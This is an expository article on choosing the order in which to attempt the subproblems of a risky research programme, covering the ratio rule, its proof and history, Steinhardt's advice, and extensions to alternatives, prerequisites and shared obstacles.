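# Choosing which subproblems to test first in research with uncertain chances of success

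## What it means to order the subproblems of a research programme

A research programme is work towards one goal that requires solving several subproblems. A subproblem is a part of the programme that researchers can attempt separately, with success or failure, such as an intermediate result in a mathematical proof or one component of a device. Nobody knows at the outset which subproblems have solutions, and the order in which researchers attempt them determines how much effort they lose if they fail to solve one.

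The question is easiest to state for an all-needed project, which succeeds only if the researchers solve every subproblem. Each subproblem takes money or, more often, working time, and has a chance of success and a place in the order. If one fails, the project ends. The researchers save the money and time they would have spent on subproblems they had not begun, but they lose what they spent on those already solved, because the solutions had value only as parts of the whole.

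Suppose a team wants to build a portable sensor. The circuit takes six weeks to develop and has a 90% chance of working. The new detector material takes two weeks to try and has a 50% chance. If the team starts with the circuit, it spends six weeks on it and two more on the material only if the circuit works, for an expected 7.8 weeks. If it starts with the material, it spends two weeks on it and six more on the circuit only if the material works, for an expected five weeks. The chance of a working sensor is 45% either way, so in a project of this kind the order affects only the expected time.

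A plan for an all-needed project can be a fixed list. Any failure ends the work, so the team only has to choose a next step when everything so far has succeeded, and it can make those choices in advance. Coolen, Wei and colleagues, in *Project scheduling with modular project completion on a bottleneck resource*, proved that no plan that adapts to results does better than the best fixed list for such a project. They also showed that this no longer holds once a project has alternative ways of reaching the same intermediate goal.

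### Why people begin with the easy parts

Researchers often choose the less efficient of the two orders and begin with the part they are surest of. In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt writes that he used to complete the components of a project from easiest to hardest. Often he would finish all the easy ones, then meet an obstacle in the hard one so basic that he had to scrap the plan and make another. For example, he might work for some time to make sure that an algorithm was statistically consistent (roughly, that its estimates approach the truth as data accumulate), then realise that it was too inflexible for realistic uses.

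The early work was mostly wasted because Steinhardt usually had to rethink the entire structure, and the finished pieces had been built for the old one. If he could have replaced only the hard part, those pieces would still have been useful.

The habit is attractive because familiar work is a warm-up for the rest and produces visible progress from the first day. People may also put off the uncertain part, without quite noticing, because it could show that the whole plan is mistaken.

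Steinhardt reported that he made little research progress for more than a year before he changed his approach, and that afterwards he completed a project every four months on average. He expected the same ideas to at least double the productivity of anyone not already using something similar. These figures are one researcher's account of himself, with no comparison group, and he acknowledged that other changes contributed, so they give little idea of how much a different order would help anyone else. His explanation of how the waste arises doesn't depend on the figures, and the sensor example shows the same mechanism on a smaller scale.

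Starting with the easy parts is sometimes correct. If all the subproblems are equally likely to fail, the quickest should come first, because an early failure may make the slower ones unnecessary. Steinhardt thought the risks were rarely equal.

### What "hard" can mean

As Steinhardt pointed out, a sense that something is hard probably mixes the likelihood of failure with the time the task will take, and perhaps with other things. Always starting with the hardest part may therefore be a poor rule. At least three properties are worth separating: how likely a subproblem is to fail, how long it will take, and how unpleasant it is.

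A high chance of failure is a reason to test a subproblem early, because an early failure spares the researchers all the work that would have followed. If a subproblem is slow, that is a reason to leave it until later, because researchers spend time on the early subproblems even when the project later fails. Steinhardt compared two tasks. One is a detailed, tricky calculation that the researcher expects to finish in a few days, having done many like it. The other will probably take much less time, but it is more likely to run into unforeseen difficulty because the researcher has never done anything like it. The unfamiliar task should come first, even though many people would call the calculation harder. Steinhardt held that this would usually be true even if the calculation were somewhat more likely to fail, because it takes so much longer. The ratio rule makes the trade-off exact by having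 researchers try subproblems in increasing order of time required divided by chance of failure.

The unpleasantness of a task should not affect that ratio. Preparing a large collection of text for a machine learning experiment can mean finding enough disk space, converting the files into a usable format and merging in other sources, such as lists of nouns and verbs. The time this takes counts in the ratio, and the data may turn out to be unsuitable, but the tedium is not evidence of how likely the work is to fail. A researcher who resolves to "do the hard thing first" can easily spend a month on a dreary and fairly safe job, and feel disciplined about it, before testing a part of the project that looks fun but is more likely to fail.

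The word "tractability" also combines two things. It refers to how likely a problem is to be solved for a given amount of effort, so a problem may be intractable because it probably has no solution or because its solution would take ten years to reach. The difference matters when choosing an order, since a quick attempt may reveal that a problem probably has no solution but can make little progress on one that needs ten years of work.

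### The assumptions of the simplest model

The simplest model of the choice rests on several assumptions, all of which real research violates. It assumes that the project needs all of its subproblems solved and that their outcomes are independent, so success or failure at one does not change the chances of the others. It assumes that the researchers know every cost and every chance beforehand, and that after each attempt they have either solved the subproblem or know that they cannot. It also assumes, usually implicitly, that the team works on one subproblem at a time and can take them in any order.

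Many programmes do not need every part to succeed, because there is more than one way to do a given job. Coolen and colleagues therefore modelled a research project as a set of modules, each containing one or more activities with the same target, and counted a module as successful if any of its activities succeeds. For example, a researcher whose first data set proves unsuitable will normally look for another, and may try four before concluding that no suitable one exists. Goals can also change. The model assumes one fixed problem that may or may not be possible, but Steinhardt remarked that in practice researchers often need to find out how interesting a problem they can feasibly solve. He doubted that this altered the principles much. It can matter, though, because a team that can fall back on a lesser result keeps some of the value of its earlier work, and so has less reason to tackle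 the riskiest part early.

Subproblems are not independent when the same obstacle can block several of them. Steinhardt recalled spending months on different approaches to a problem before he saw that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have learned from the first couple of weeks' results. In a proof, the strength of the result from one step can determine how much work the next step requires. In an experiment, three parts of the set-up may all have to be right before any of them gives a usable signal. Dependence also makes the best order much harder to find. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of research on ordering tests, reports that when outcomes are dependent, finding the best order is NP-complete even if the project simply needs every part to succeed. No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast as the number of parts grows.

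Steinhardt called the costs and probabilities in his own examples completely made up, and in practice he sorted tasks into rough bands of probability. He was better at estimating time. With practice, his predictions were off by about 30% on average, with occasional large misses. The time a task takes can also depend on the order of the tasks. A script that automates a chore shortens every later task, which is a reason to write it early, but a researcher who waits learns more about which script is worth writing.

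The assumption that each activity gives a clear result is perhaps the furthest from ordinary research. In the model used by Coolen and colleagues, the team pays for an activity when it starts and learns the outcome when it ends. This suits a toxicity test, which a candidate drug either passes or fails, but it doesn't suit mathematics well. Someone who has failed to prove an intermediate result after three weeks doesn't know whether the result is false, whether it needs a different technique, or whether a fourth week would have been enough. Steinhardt argued that a general approach may have a thousand possible implementations, so a person who has tried one of them has learned little about the approach. He used a separate calculation for failures that come to light partway through an attempt.

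Researchers cannot always choose the order. A team that wants to train a model on new data seems to have to collect the data first, even if training is the step most likely to fail.

### From factory inspection to research planning

The assumptions look odd for research partly because engineers first developed the model for a different purpose. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* describes a manufactured item that must pass each of several tests at final inspection. Each test has a cost and a known chance of rejecting the item, and inspection stops at the first rejection. The aim is to find the order that costs least on average. Ordering the subproblems of a project has the same mathematical form, with the project as the item, each attempt at a subproblem as a test, and abandoning the project as rejection.

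Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, traced the formal statement of the problem to H. Walter Price, who published it in the *Journal of Industrial Engineering* in 1959. Price's method computes the expected cost of every possible order and picks the lowest. Five tests have 120 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so the method soon becomes impractical. In 1960 L. G. Mitten proved in the same journal that sorting the tests by the ratio rule gives the order with the lowest expected cost without enumerating them all.

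A factory runs the same tests on thousands of items, so it can estimate rejection rates from its records, and its average cost per item will be close to the expected cost. A research programme happens only once, so its chances of success are a matter of judgement, and even a good order can turn out badly.

Engineers soon loosened the original assumptions. In 1965 P. S. Mankekar and Mitten studied sequences in which some tests must precede others. In a 1971 thesis on basic training in the United States Army, John E. Miller allowed recruits to retake a failed subject, up to a limit, before they failed out of the programme. Grieshop then let the manager choose that limit along with the order of the subjects. Allowing repeated attempts brings the model closer to research, where people seldom give up on a subproblem after a single try.

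In *Some Reliability Fault-Testing Models*, Butterworth (1972) studied the related problem of finding out whether a machine works by testing its components one at a time. He considered machines that work if at least a given number of their components work. These include machines that need every component, like a project that needs every subproblem to succeed, and machines that need only one, like a project with several independent ways of reaching the same goal. The general problem is now called sequential testing, and Ünlüyurt's review covers applications as varied as database queries, fault diagnosis and network connectivity.

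Researchers also studied ordering in research and development (R&D). Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, considered a research problem with many possible technical approaches, each with a low chance of success, and asked how different schedules for trying them affect the project's cost and expected time to completion. By the early 1970s, writers on engineering management were proposing ways to order the tasks of a development project that might be abandoned before its end. Granot and Zuckerman (1991), in *Optimal Sequencing and Resource Allocation in Research and Development Projects*, modelled the order of activities together with the resources each should receive. Yet De Reyck and Leus (2008), in *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail*, wrote that the literature on project planning had typically ignored technological failure and scheduled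 only for the case in which the project succeeds.

Planning a project also involves deciding whether to stop early, which diagnosing a machine does not. As Coolen and colleagues noted, an inspector keeps testing until the state of the system is known, whereas a firm may drop a project whose remaining chance of success no longer justifies its remaining cost, even if nothing has failed for certain.

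Steinhardt, writing from a researcher's perspective, developed his rules from small worked examples in machine learning and mathematics. He extended them to what he called de-risking, which means using quick partial tests to learn whether a task is feasible before trying to complete it. His general advice was to start with whatever yields the most information per unit of time.

His own field includes AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A proposed alignment method often rests on several unproven claims, and one false claim can be enough to make the method fail. People who work on these methods therefore face much the same choice as the team with the sensor. Some of them look for a fatal flaw in a proposal before developing it further, and they disagree about whether research should begin with the hardest part of the problem.

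## The cheapest order when every subproblem must be solved

A team that knows what each subproblem costs and how likely it is to succeed can calculate the average cost of any order. Let c₁ be the cost of the first subproblem on the team's list and p₁ its chance of success, let c₂ and p₂ be the same quantities for the second, and so on. The team always pays c₁. It pays c₂ only if the first subproblem succeeds, and c₃ only if the first two both succeed. The expected cost of the order is therefore

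c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

with each cost multiplied by the chance that the team gets that far. The costs can be in money or in working time, provided they are all in the same unit. Multiplying the chances together is valid only if the outcomes are independent.

Consider a programme with three subproblems. A takes six months and has a 90% chance of success, B takes three months and has a 50% chance, and C takes one month and has an 80% chance. Assume that the team learns the outcome of an attempt only after spending the full time on it. If it works in the order C, B, A, it always spends one month on C. It has a 0.8 chance of going on to spend three months on B, and a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of going on to spend six on A. The expected time is 1 + 2.4 + 2.4 = 5.8 months. The same calculation for all six orders gives these results:

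| Order | Rule that leads to it | Expected months |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | ratio rule; also quickest first | 5.8 |
| B, C, A | riskiest first | 5.9 |
| B, A, C | | 6.45 |
| C, A, B | | 7.96 |
| A, C, B | likeliest to succeed first | 9.06 |
| A, B, C | slowest first | 9.15 |

In every order, the chance of solving all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, and a programme that succeeds takes ten months. The differences in the table therefore come entirely from the programmes that fail. The team abandons a failing programme after about 3.4 months on average with the order C, B, A, and after about 8.5 months with A, C, B.

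### The ratio rule and its proof

The ratio rule gives the cheapest order without a table. It puts the subproblems in increasing order of cost divided by chance of failure, 1 − p. The ratios are 6/0.1 = 60 for A, 3/0.5 = 6 for B and 1/0.2 = 5 for C, so the order is C, B, A.

The proof compares two neighbours on the list. Take any order, pick two subproblems i and j that stand next to each other, and let P be the chance that the team gets as far as this pair. If i comes first, the pair adds P(cᵢ + pᵢcⱼ) to the expected cost. If j comes first, it adds P(cⱼ + pⱼcᵢ). Swapping them changes nothing else. The team has already dealt with everything earlier on the list, and it goes on to the later subproblems only if both i and j succeed, which is equally likely either way round. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that putting i first is cheaper exactly when

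cᵢ(1 − pⱼ) < cⱼ(1 − pᵢ), or equivalently cᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) < cⱼ/(1 − pⱼ).

Any list that breaks the rule has a subproblem with a larger ratio immediately before one with a smaller ratio. Swapping those two cannot raise the expected cost. Repeating such swaps eventually puts the list in increasing order of the ratio, without raising the expected cost at any step. Since this works from any starting list, no order has a lower expected cost than the sorted one. Subproblems with equal ratios can go in any order, and one that is certain to succeed goes last, because testing it early cannot reduce the expected cost.

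The swap also shows how much time is lost by choosing the wrong order. In the example, starting with B instead of C adds 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 months, or about three days. The loss is small because the two ratios, 6 and 5, are close. Starting with A and then trying B, when B should have come first, adds 2.7 months.

A team that has to guess its probabilities may lose little time by choosing the wrong order. C belongs before B only if its chance of failure is above one in six. If C's true chance of success were 85% rather than the estimated 80%, B should come first, but a team that still began with C would lose only 0.05 months, or a day and a half. Errors of this size in the estimates for B and C would not move A earlier in the order.

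In *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues used the same swap to prove a more general result for teams that can work on several subproblems at once. They treated the subproblems worked on in the same time slot as a batch. A batch's cost is the total cost of its members, and its chance of failure is the chance that at least one of them fails. Once the team has decided what goes into each batch, it should run the batches in increasing order of cost divided by chance of failure.

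They also proved that in their model a deadline is the only reason to run subproblems side by side. Suppose that A, B and C each take the same amount of calendar time, and that their figures of six, three and one are months of paid work. A team with only two time slots would do best to run B and C together and then A, which takes an expected 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.4 months of work. That is 0.6 months more than the best one-at-a-time order, because the team now works on B even when C fails, but it finishes earlier. Deciding which subproblems to run together is much harder than sorting a list. Agnetis and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, and that choosing the batch with the lowest ratio at each step can give a plan that requires many times more work than the best one.

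### When the riskiest part should come first

If the subproblems take about the same time, the ratio depends only on the chance of failure, so the riskiest should come first. When the times differ, it can be better to put a quick and fairly safe subproblem before a slow and risky one. For example, C is much more likely to succeed than B, but it should come first because it takes a third of the time.

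A subproblem can take so long to test that no amount of doubt about it would justify starting with it. Even if A were certain to fail, its ratio would be 6/1 = 6, which ties with B and is still above C. This is because three months on B have an even chance of ending the programme, so half the time the team would not need to test A.

Riskiest-first did almost as well as the ratio rule in the table, but only because B is both risky and fairly quick. With a twelve-month subproblem that has a 40% chance of success and a one-month subproblem that has a 60% chance, the work takes 12.4 months on average if the riskier one goes first and 8.2 months if the quicker one does.

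The ratio is easier to interpret upside down, as the chance of failure that the team resolves per month of work. C resolves 20 percentage points a month, B about 17, and A less than 2. *It's Usually Better To Do The Hard Things First...But Not Always*, a column on product development in the trade magazine *Electronic Design*, gives the same advice. It recommends tackling the greatest risks first as a general rule, but says that a task should come earlier the more risk it removes per dollar, or per day if speed matters most. Drug developers, for example, test compounds in animals before people because animal tests are much faster and cheaper, even though they remove less of the risk.

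The column also gives engineers' reasons for doing easy tasks first. Early progress raises the team's spirits and impresses managers, who then provide resources more readily and interfere less. The author does not think these benefits justify changing the order, because there are better ways to motivate managers and teams. Under the ratio rule, such benefits would count only if they changed the cost of the later work or its chance of success. Early results do change these if they decide whether a project keeps its funding, but the simple formula leaves out this effect.

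The column also makes an exception for risks that may resolve themselves. Demand for a new feature may be hard to predict at the start of a project and much easier to predict a year later, so it can make sense to wait. The ratio rule cannot represent this because it assumes that a subproblem's cost and chance of success don't depend on when the team attempts it.

### Steinhardt's calculation of time saved

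Steinhardt offered two ways to measure how informative a task is per unit of time, but did not state the ratio rule. He applied both measures to an easy task that takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard task that takes four hours and has a 40% chance.

His first method compares the expected time saved by each order. If the researcher does the easy task first, there is a 10% chance that it fails and they can skip the 240-minute hard task, which saves 24 minutes on average. If they do the hard task first, there is a 60% chance that it fails and they can skip the 30-minute easy task, which saves 18 minutes on average. Both tasks together take 270 minutes, so the easy task should come first, with an expected time of 246 minutes rather than 252.

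Steinhardt noted that the hard task should go first if it takes only two hours, or if the easy task has a 95% chance of success. This is already true when the hard task takes less than three hours, or when the easy task's chance is above 92.5%. At exactly three hours or 92.5%, the two orders are equally good.

For two tasks, this method is equivalent to the ratio rule. Doing i first saves (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ on average and doing j first saves (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ, which are the two quantities compared in the proof. The ratios here are 30/0.1 = 300 minutes for the easy task and 240/0.6 = 400 minutes for the hard one.

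The method also works for more than two tasks. Each task has its own ratio, which doesn't depend on the other tasks, so a researcher with ten tasks needs to calculate ten ratios and sort them. Because each comparison is only between two numbers, there can't be a cycle in which one task belongs before a second, the second before a third, and the third before the first. Steinhardt was therefore mistaken in saying that the method soon becomes unworkable for more than two tasks because a researcher with K tasks must consider all K! possible orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1).

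The result was known long before Steinhardt wrote about it. Mitten proved it in 1960, and Agnetis and colleagues also cite Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who each found the rule independently in a different setting. In *Organizations of unsuccessful R&D projects*, Joyce (1971), of Bell Telephone Laboratories, applied the idea of a cheapest order to research. He gave what he called a comparatively simple procedure for ordering the necessary tasks of an applied research project that might fail before the end.

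Different fields have kept rediscovering the problem under different names. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists "pipelined filter ordering", "selection ordering" and "satisficing search" among them, and describes sorting by the ratio as well known and simple. According to Ünlüyurt, every other kind of sequential testing problem with a known solution is a generalisation of this one or of its mirror image, in which a single success is enough. Even so, the mistaken remark has spread. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time*, a blog post that explains Steinhardt's methods to a business audience, repeats it as a reason to prefer his second method. (The post's author later disowned it, for reasons that have nothing to do with this calculation.)

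### Failures that appear partway through

The advantage of Steinhardt's second method is that failure can come to light at any moment. In the first method, a researcher finds out that a task has failed only after spending the full time on it. For the second, Steinhardt assumed that the chance of discovering failure in the next minute is the same however long the researcher has already been working. For example, a 30-minute task with a 15% chance of failure has a slightly more than 0.5% chance of failing in each minute that the researcher works on it.

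The failure rate, written λ, is this chance per unit of working time. With a constant rate, the chance that no failure has appeared after time t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A task that takes time T succeeds if no failure has appeared by the end, so its chance of success p must equal e^(−λT). Solving for the rate gives

λ = ln(1/p)/T,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Steinhardt's advice was to do the tasks with the highest failure rates first, so that failures come to light as early as possible.

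The easy task has a failure rate of ln(1/0.9)/0.5, or about 0.21 per hour, and the hard task has a rate of ln(1/0.4)/4, or about 0.23 per hour. This method puts the hard task first, which reverses the earlier answer.

The reversal comes from the expected time spent on each task, which is less than the full T because the researcher may stop early. The researcher is still working at time t with probability e^(−λt), and integrating this from 0 to T gives an expected time of (1 − p)/λ. For the easy task this is about 28.5 minutes, close to the full 30, because the researcher nearly always finishes it. For the hard task it is about 157 minutes, well below the full 240, because 60% of attempts end early.

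With these shorter times in the original formula, doing the easy task first takes an average of 28.5 + 0.9 × 157, or about 170 minutes, and doing the hard task first takes an average of 157 + 0.4 × 28.5, or about 168.5 minutes. Doing the hard task first is faster by less than two minutes.

Sorting by failure rate is therefore the ratio rule applied to expected time. Dividing the expected time, (1 − p)/λ, by the chance of failure, 1 − p, gives 1/λ, so putting the smallest ratio first means putting the largest λ first. The proof by swapping still holds because it uses only each subproblem's expected time and the chance of solving it.

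Both methods apply the same rule but make different assumptions about when failures appear. The choice between them hardly matters for tasks that will probably succeed, because ln(1/p) is close to 1 − p when p is close to 1. At a 90% chance of success the two quantities are 0.105 and 0.1, but at 40% they are 0.92 and 0.6. Using ln(1/p) moves likely failures earlier, which can change the order when two tasks have similar ratios. In the example with A, B and C, assuming a constant failure rate puts B ahead of C, and the order B, C, A takes 4.89 months on average, compared with 4.91 for C, B, A.

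The methods agree when tasks differ more. In Steinhardt's comparison, the long, familiar calculation takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while the short, unfamiliar task takes two hours and has a 65% chance. Doing the unfamiliar task first saves 4.2 hours on average, compared with 0.2 hours for doing the calculation first. The unfamiliar task's failure rate per hour is also about 25 times as high.

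Steinhardt thought that both assumptions about timing were probably somewhat wrong in practice. A more realistic approach is to estimate how long it would take to discover that an attempt will fail. A Commoncog article does this for programming work, where an obstacle might appear within the first hour of reading about a problem or only after half a day of building a prototype. The expected time in the ratio must still include the full duration of successful attempts. If failure on the four-hour task always becomes clear after exactly one hour, the task's expected time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 hours and its ratio is 2.2/0.6, or about 220 minutes. That puts it ahead of the easy task, whose ratio is 300 minutes if its failures appear only at the end.

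If a task's failure rate is constant, a researcher who has chosen the right task gains nothing by switching to another partway through. The unfinished part has the same failure rate as the whole task had, so it keeps its place in the order. In research, however, the failure rate often changes as the work proceeds. Someone who has spent a week on a method without meeting an obstacle may reasonably believe that the riskiest part is done, and in that case the rest of the task can wait.

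### How much a better order can save

Steinhardt wrote that sorting tasks by failure rate should improve efficiency by a factor of two to three. He offered no measurement to support this and didn't say which order he was comparing it with, though the context suggests working from easiest to hardest.

The model allows a partial check. Suppose a researcher works through a series of similar programmes, abandoning each one that fails. Since the order doesn't affect the chance of success, the average time per completed programme is the expected time per attempt divided by that chance. In the A, B, C example, this is about 16 months (5.8/0.36) with the ratio rule and about 25 months (9.06/0.36) when the researcher starts with the part most likely to succeed. The improvement is a factor of 1.56, the same as for a single attempt.

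Agnetis and colleagues proved that the worst order has an expected cost at most 1/S times that of the best, where S is the programme's overall chance of success. No order costs more than all the subproblems together, and every order has an expected cost of at least S times that total, because the team reaches each subproblem with probability at least S. The same limit holds when failures appear partway through a subproblem, with expected times in place of full times.

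A twofold gain is therefore impossible if a programme's chance of success is above one in two, and a threefold gain is impossible if it is above one in three. Many research projects are riskier than that, so the limit alone doesn't refute Steinhardt's claim. But actual gains are usually well below the limit. In the A, B, C example, the limit is about 2.8, while the worst order costs only 1.58 times as much as the best.

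Steinhardt's worked cases don't reach a factor of two either. For the 30-minute and four-hour tasks, the better order improves on the worse one by about 2% if failures appear at the end of a task, and by less than 1% if they can appear at any time. For the 12-hour and two-hour tasks, the better order cuts the expected time from 13.8 hours to 9.8, a factor of 1.4. The overall chance of success in that case is 58.5%, so no reordering could have reached a factor of two.

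A gain as large as the one Steinhardt described requires a programme whose parts differ more in length and risk. Suppose one part takes six months and has a 90% chance of success, while the other takes one month and has a 20% chance. Starting with the long, safe part takes 6.9 months on average, just over three times the 2.2 months it takes when starting with the short, risky one. A researcher who regularly left short, risky parts until last could therefore gain as much as Steinhardt claimed from reordering alone. His account of finishing the easy components and then having to discard them resembles this case, but he didn't report the durations and chances of success needed to confirm the match.

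The gain also depends on how the team ordered its work before. In the A, B, C example, switching to the ratio rule saves about three days for a team that used to start with the riskiest part, and more than three months for one that used to start with the safest.

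## Alternatives, prerequisites, shared obstacles and results useful on their own

Relaxing some of the assumptions behind the ratio rule requires only a small change to the formula, while relaxing others makes the best order very hard to find.

### Alternative approaches to one subproblem

If any one of several approaches would solve a subproblem, the team can stop at the first success, so it should try them in increasing order of cost divided by chance of success. The proof again compares the two possible orders of neighbouring approaches. Trying i before j costs cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ on average, and trying j before i costs cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ, so i should go first exactly when cᵢ/pᵢ < cⱼ/pⱼ. Among approaches with equal costs, the team should start with the one most likely to work, which is the opposite of the order for subproblems that must all succeed.

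In the earlier example, subproblem B takes three months and has a 50% chance of success. Suppose instead that there are two approaches to B. Approach X takes two months and has a 40% chance, and approach Y takes three months and has a 30% chance. The ratio of time to chance of success is 2/0.4 = 5 for X and 3/0.3 = 10 for Y, so the team tries X first because its ratio is lower. The team spends two months on X and has a 0.6 chance of needing three more for Y, so the average is 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 months. Starting with Y would take 4.4 months on average. In either order, the chance of solving B is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58.

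The team can then treat B as a single block that takes 3.8 months and has a 58% chance of success. Its ratio is 3.8/0.42, or about 9, which lies between C's 5 and A's 60. The best order is still C, B, A, which takes 1 + 0.8 × 3.8 + 0.464 × 6, or about 6.8 months. The second approach raises the programme's chance of success from 36% to about 42%.

A team that has started on B has no reason to leave it when X fails. With only Y left, the ratio for the rest of B is 3/0.7, or about 4.3, well below the 9 that B had at the start. The ratio always falls when one approach fails and others remain. Suppose an approach costs c and fails with chance q, while the remaining approaches have expected cost E and all fail with chance Q. The ratio for the whole block is (c + qE)/(qQ), which is always larger than E/Q, the ratio for the remaining approaches.

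### How deeply the blocks can nest

An approach may require several steps, each step may have alternative approaches, those approaches may have steps of their own, and so on. Joyce described research projects with this structure in 1971. An obvious way to plan such a project is to start with the smallest groups and work upwards. The team finds the best order within each group, replaces the group with a single block that has the group's overall cost and chance of success, and repeats this until only one list remains.

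Greiner, Hayward and Molloy proved in *Optimal Depth-First Strategies for And-Or Trees* (2002) that this method finds the cheapest plan if the structure has at most two levels. This covers a programme whose subproblems each have alternative approaches, as in the example with X and Y, and a goal with alternative routes, each made up of necessary steps. With more levels, the method finds only the cheapest of the plans that finish with each group before working on anything outside it.

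Their counterexample has three levels and concerns a baby who likes a food if it is sweet, or if it contains milk together with either fruit or cereal. Each test costs one unit. The chance of a positive result is 30% for sweetness, 80% for milk, 20% for fruit and 70% for cereal. The block method tests for sweetness first and then, as far as necessary, for milk, cereal and fruit, at an average cost of 2.428. Testing for cereal first reduces the average to 2.392. If the food contains cereal, the next test is for milk. If it doesn't, the next test is for sweetness, and fruit and milk are tested later if necessary. The cereal result helps early on because it shows whether the baby is more likely to like the food for its sweetness or for its combination of ingredients. This is true even if the tester then switches to sweetness before finishing the tests for that combination.

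The saving here is only 1.5%, but Greiner and colleagues constructed projects for which the block method does almost as badly as possible. With n tests of equal cost, no plan can cost more than n times as much as the cheapest plan. For any ε above zero, there is a project for which the block method costs n^(1−ε) times as much as the cheapest plan. These projects are deliberately extreme, and the baby's food example is probably the better guide for a project with a handful of parts.

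The method has often been mistaken for optimal. Boros and Unluyurt (1999), in *Sequential Testing of Series-Parallel Systems of Small Depth*, gave counterexamples to its optimality that disproved some published claims. Ünlüyurt notes that a later study of how to defend a system against an attacker also wrongly treated essentially the same method as optimal. Joyce offered his procedure for any depth of nesting, but it probably works only for plans that keep the tasks of each group together, because otherwise it would settle an open question. According to Happach, Hellerstein and Lidbetter (2020), in *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems*, nobody knows whether a fast algorithm for the best adaptive plan exists, even when all tests cost the same.

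The problem can be solved exactly for small projects. *Finding optimal satisficing strategies for and-or trees*, a longer study of the same problem, presents an exact algorithm whose running time grows roughly as d²(r + 1)^d, where d is the number of groups at the lowest level and r is the size of the largest group. Three groups of five tests take about 2,000 steps, but ten groups of five take about six billion.

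A team could also follow a fixed list until the project has succeeded or failed. Happach and colleagues found a method for making a list that costs at most eight times as much as the best one. Even the best fixed list usually costs more than an adaptive plan, because a team that adapts can skip the remaining steps of an approach once one has failed.

### Alternatives that are not worth trying

The calculations so far assume that the team continues until it succeeds or runs out of approaches. Coolen and colleagues instead gave the project a payoff and looked for the plan with the highest expected profit. That plan may leave some approaches untried.

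Suppose completing the programme is worth 18 months of work. The full plan is to solve C, try X, try Y if X fails, and then solve A. It has an expected profit of 0.418 × 18 − 6.82, or about 0.7 months. A team that never tries Y does slightly better. It starts with X, abandons the programme if X fails, and otherwise continues with C and A, for an expected profit of 0.288 × 18 − 4.32, or about 0.9 months. The full plan is better if completing the programme is worth more than about 19.3 months. Leaving out Y also changes the order, because X alone has a ratio of 2/0.6, or about 3.3, which puts it ahead of C.

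Coolen and colleagues proved two facts that simplify the search for the best plan. First, a team never needs to abandon a project immediately after a success. Second, the best next step depends only on which modules are complete and which alternatives have failed in the unfinished ones. Once module B is complete, for example, the rest of the plan is the same whether alternative X worked at once or the team had to try Y after X failed.

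### Prerequisites

Some subproblems can't begin until others are finished. Suppose the original example also has a subproblem D, which takes two months and has a 90% chance of success, so its ratio is 20. If the team can work in any order, the order is C, B, D, A. Now suppose that work on B can't begin until A is solved.

If the team always takes the subproblem with the lowest ratio among those it can start, the order is C, D, A, B, which takes 8.86 months on average. The order C, A, B, D takes 8.68 months. A is slow and unlikely to fail, so there is little reason to start it early for its own sake, but the team can't find out whether B will fail until A is done.

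A fast method finds the best order whenever each subproblem has at most one immediate prerequisite. The team first finds the subproblem with the lowest ratio. If it has no prerequisite, it goes first. If it has one, the best order puts it immediately after that prerequisite, because any work placed between them would have a higher ratio and could wait. The team then merges the two into a block and looks for the lowest ratio again.

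In the example, C goes first because it has the lowest ratio and no prerequisite. B has the next lowest ratio, 6, but it requires A, so the two are treated as a block. The block has an expected time of 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7 months and a 45% chance of success. Its ratio is 8.7/0.55, or about 16, so it goes before D.

The argument for merging fails if B requires both A and D, because B can't come immediately after both. Fast algorithms still exist for some of these cases, such as series-parallel prerequisites, which can be built up by placing groups of tasks side by side or one after another. Agnetis and colleagues credit these algorithms to Garey (1973) and Monma and Sidney (1979), among others. Kelly (1982) and De Reyck and Leus (2008) showed that the problem is NP-hard for prerequisites in general. A team with seven subproblems can still have a computer check every order, since there are at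 most 5,040.

De Reyck and Leus studied R&D projects in which every activity must succeed. They chose each activity's starting time to maximise the project's net present value, a measure of profit in which money counts for less the later it arrives. Their model therefore includes a cost of delay, which the ratio rule leaves out. Coolen and colleagues later ignored the timing of payments in their model. They also assumed that all the work needs one scarce resource, such as a specialised machine or a person with rare expertise, so only one activity can run at a time.

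### Obstacles that several approaches share

Suppose a team has three approaches to a result. Each takes three months, and none can work unless a shared, unproven assumption is true. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is, each approach has a 60% chance of working, independently of the others.

If three approaches all need the same assumption to be true, the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and each approach has a 60% chance of working if it is, then each approach has a 30% chance of success. Treating the three as independent would give a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance that at least one works. Because they share the assumption, the actual chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47%. Each failure is also evidence against the assumption, so the next approach's chance of working falls to 17% after one failure and 8% after two.

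If the team tries the approaches one after another, it spends 6.84 months on average. If it first takes one month to check whether the assumption is true, it spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 4.68 = 3.34 months and is just as likely to succeed. When the assumption is false, the check saves the nine months the team would have spent on the three approaches, so it is worth doing even if it takes up to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 months. If only one approach relied on the assumption, the limit would be 1.5 months. The value of checking an assumption grows in proportion to the work that depends on it.

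Although the best order is hard to find when outcomes depend on one another, Ünlüyurt reports a method whose average cost is at most four times the minimum. Happach and colleagues describe a greedy method with the same guarantee for the pipelined set cover problem, which includes projects in which every subproblem must succeed. The planner lists the ways the project could fail, the probability of each, and the subproblems that would reveal it. At each step, the planner chooses the subproblem that would reveal the most remaining probability of failure per unit of cost. In effect, the team follows the ratio rule but recalculates the chances after every success.

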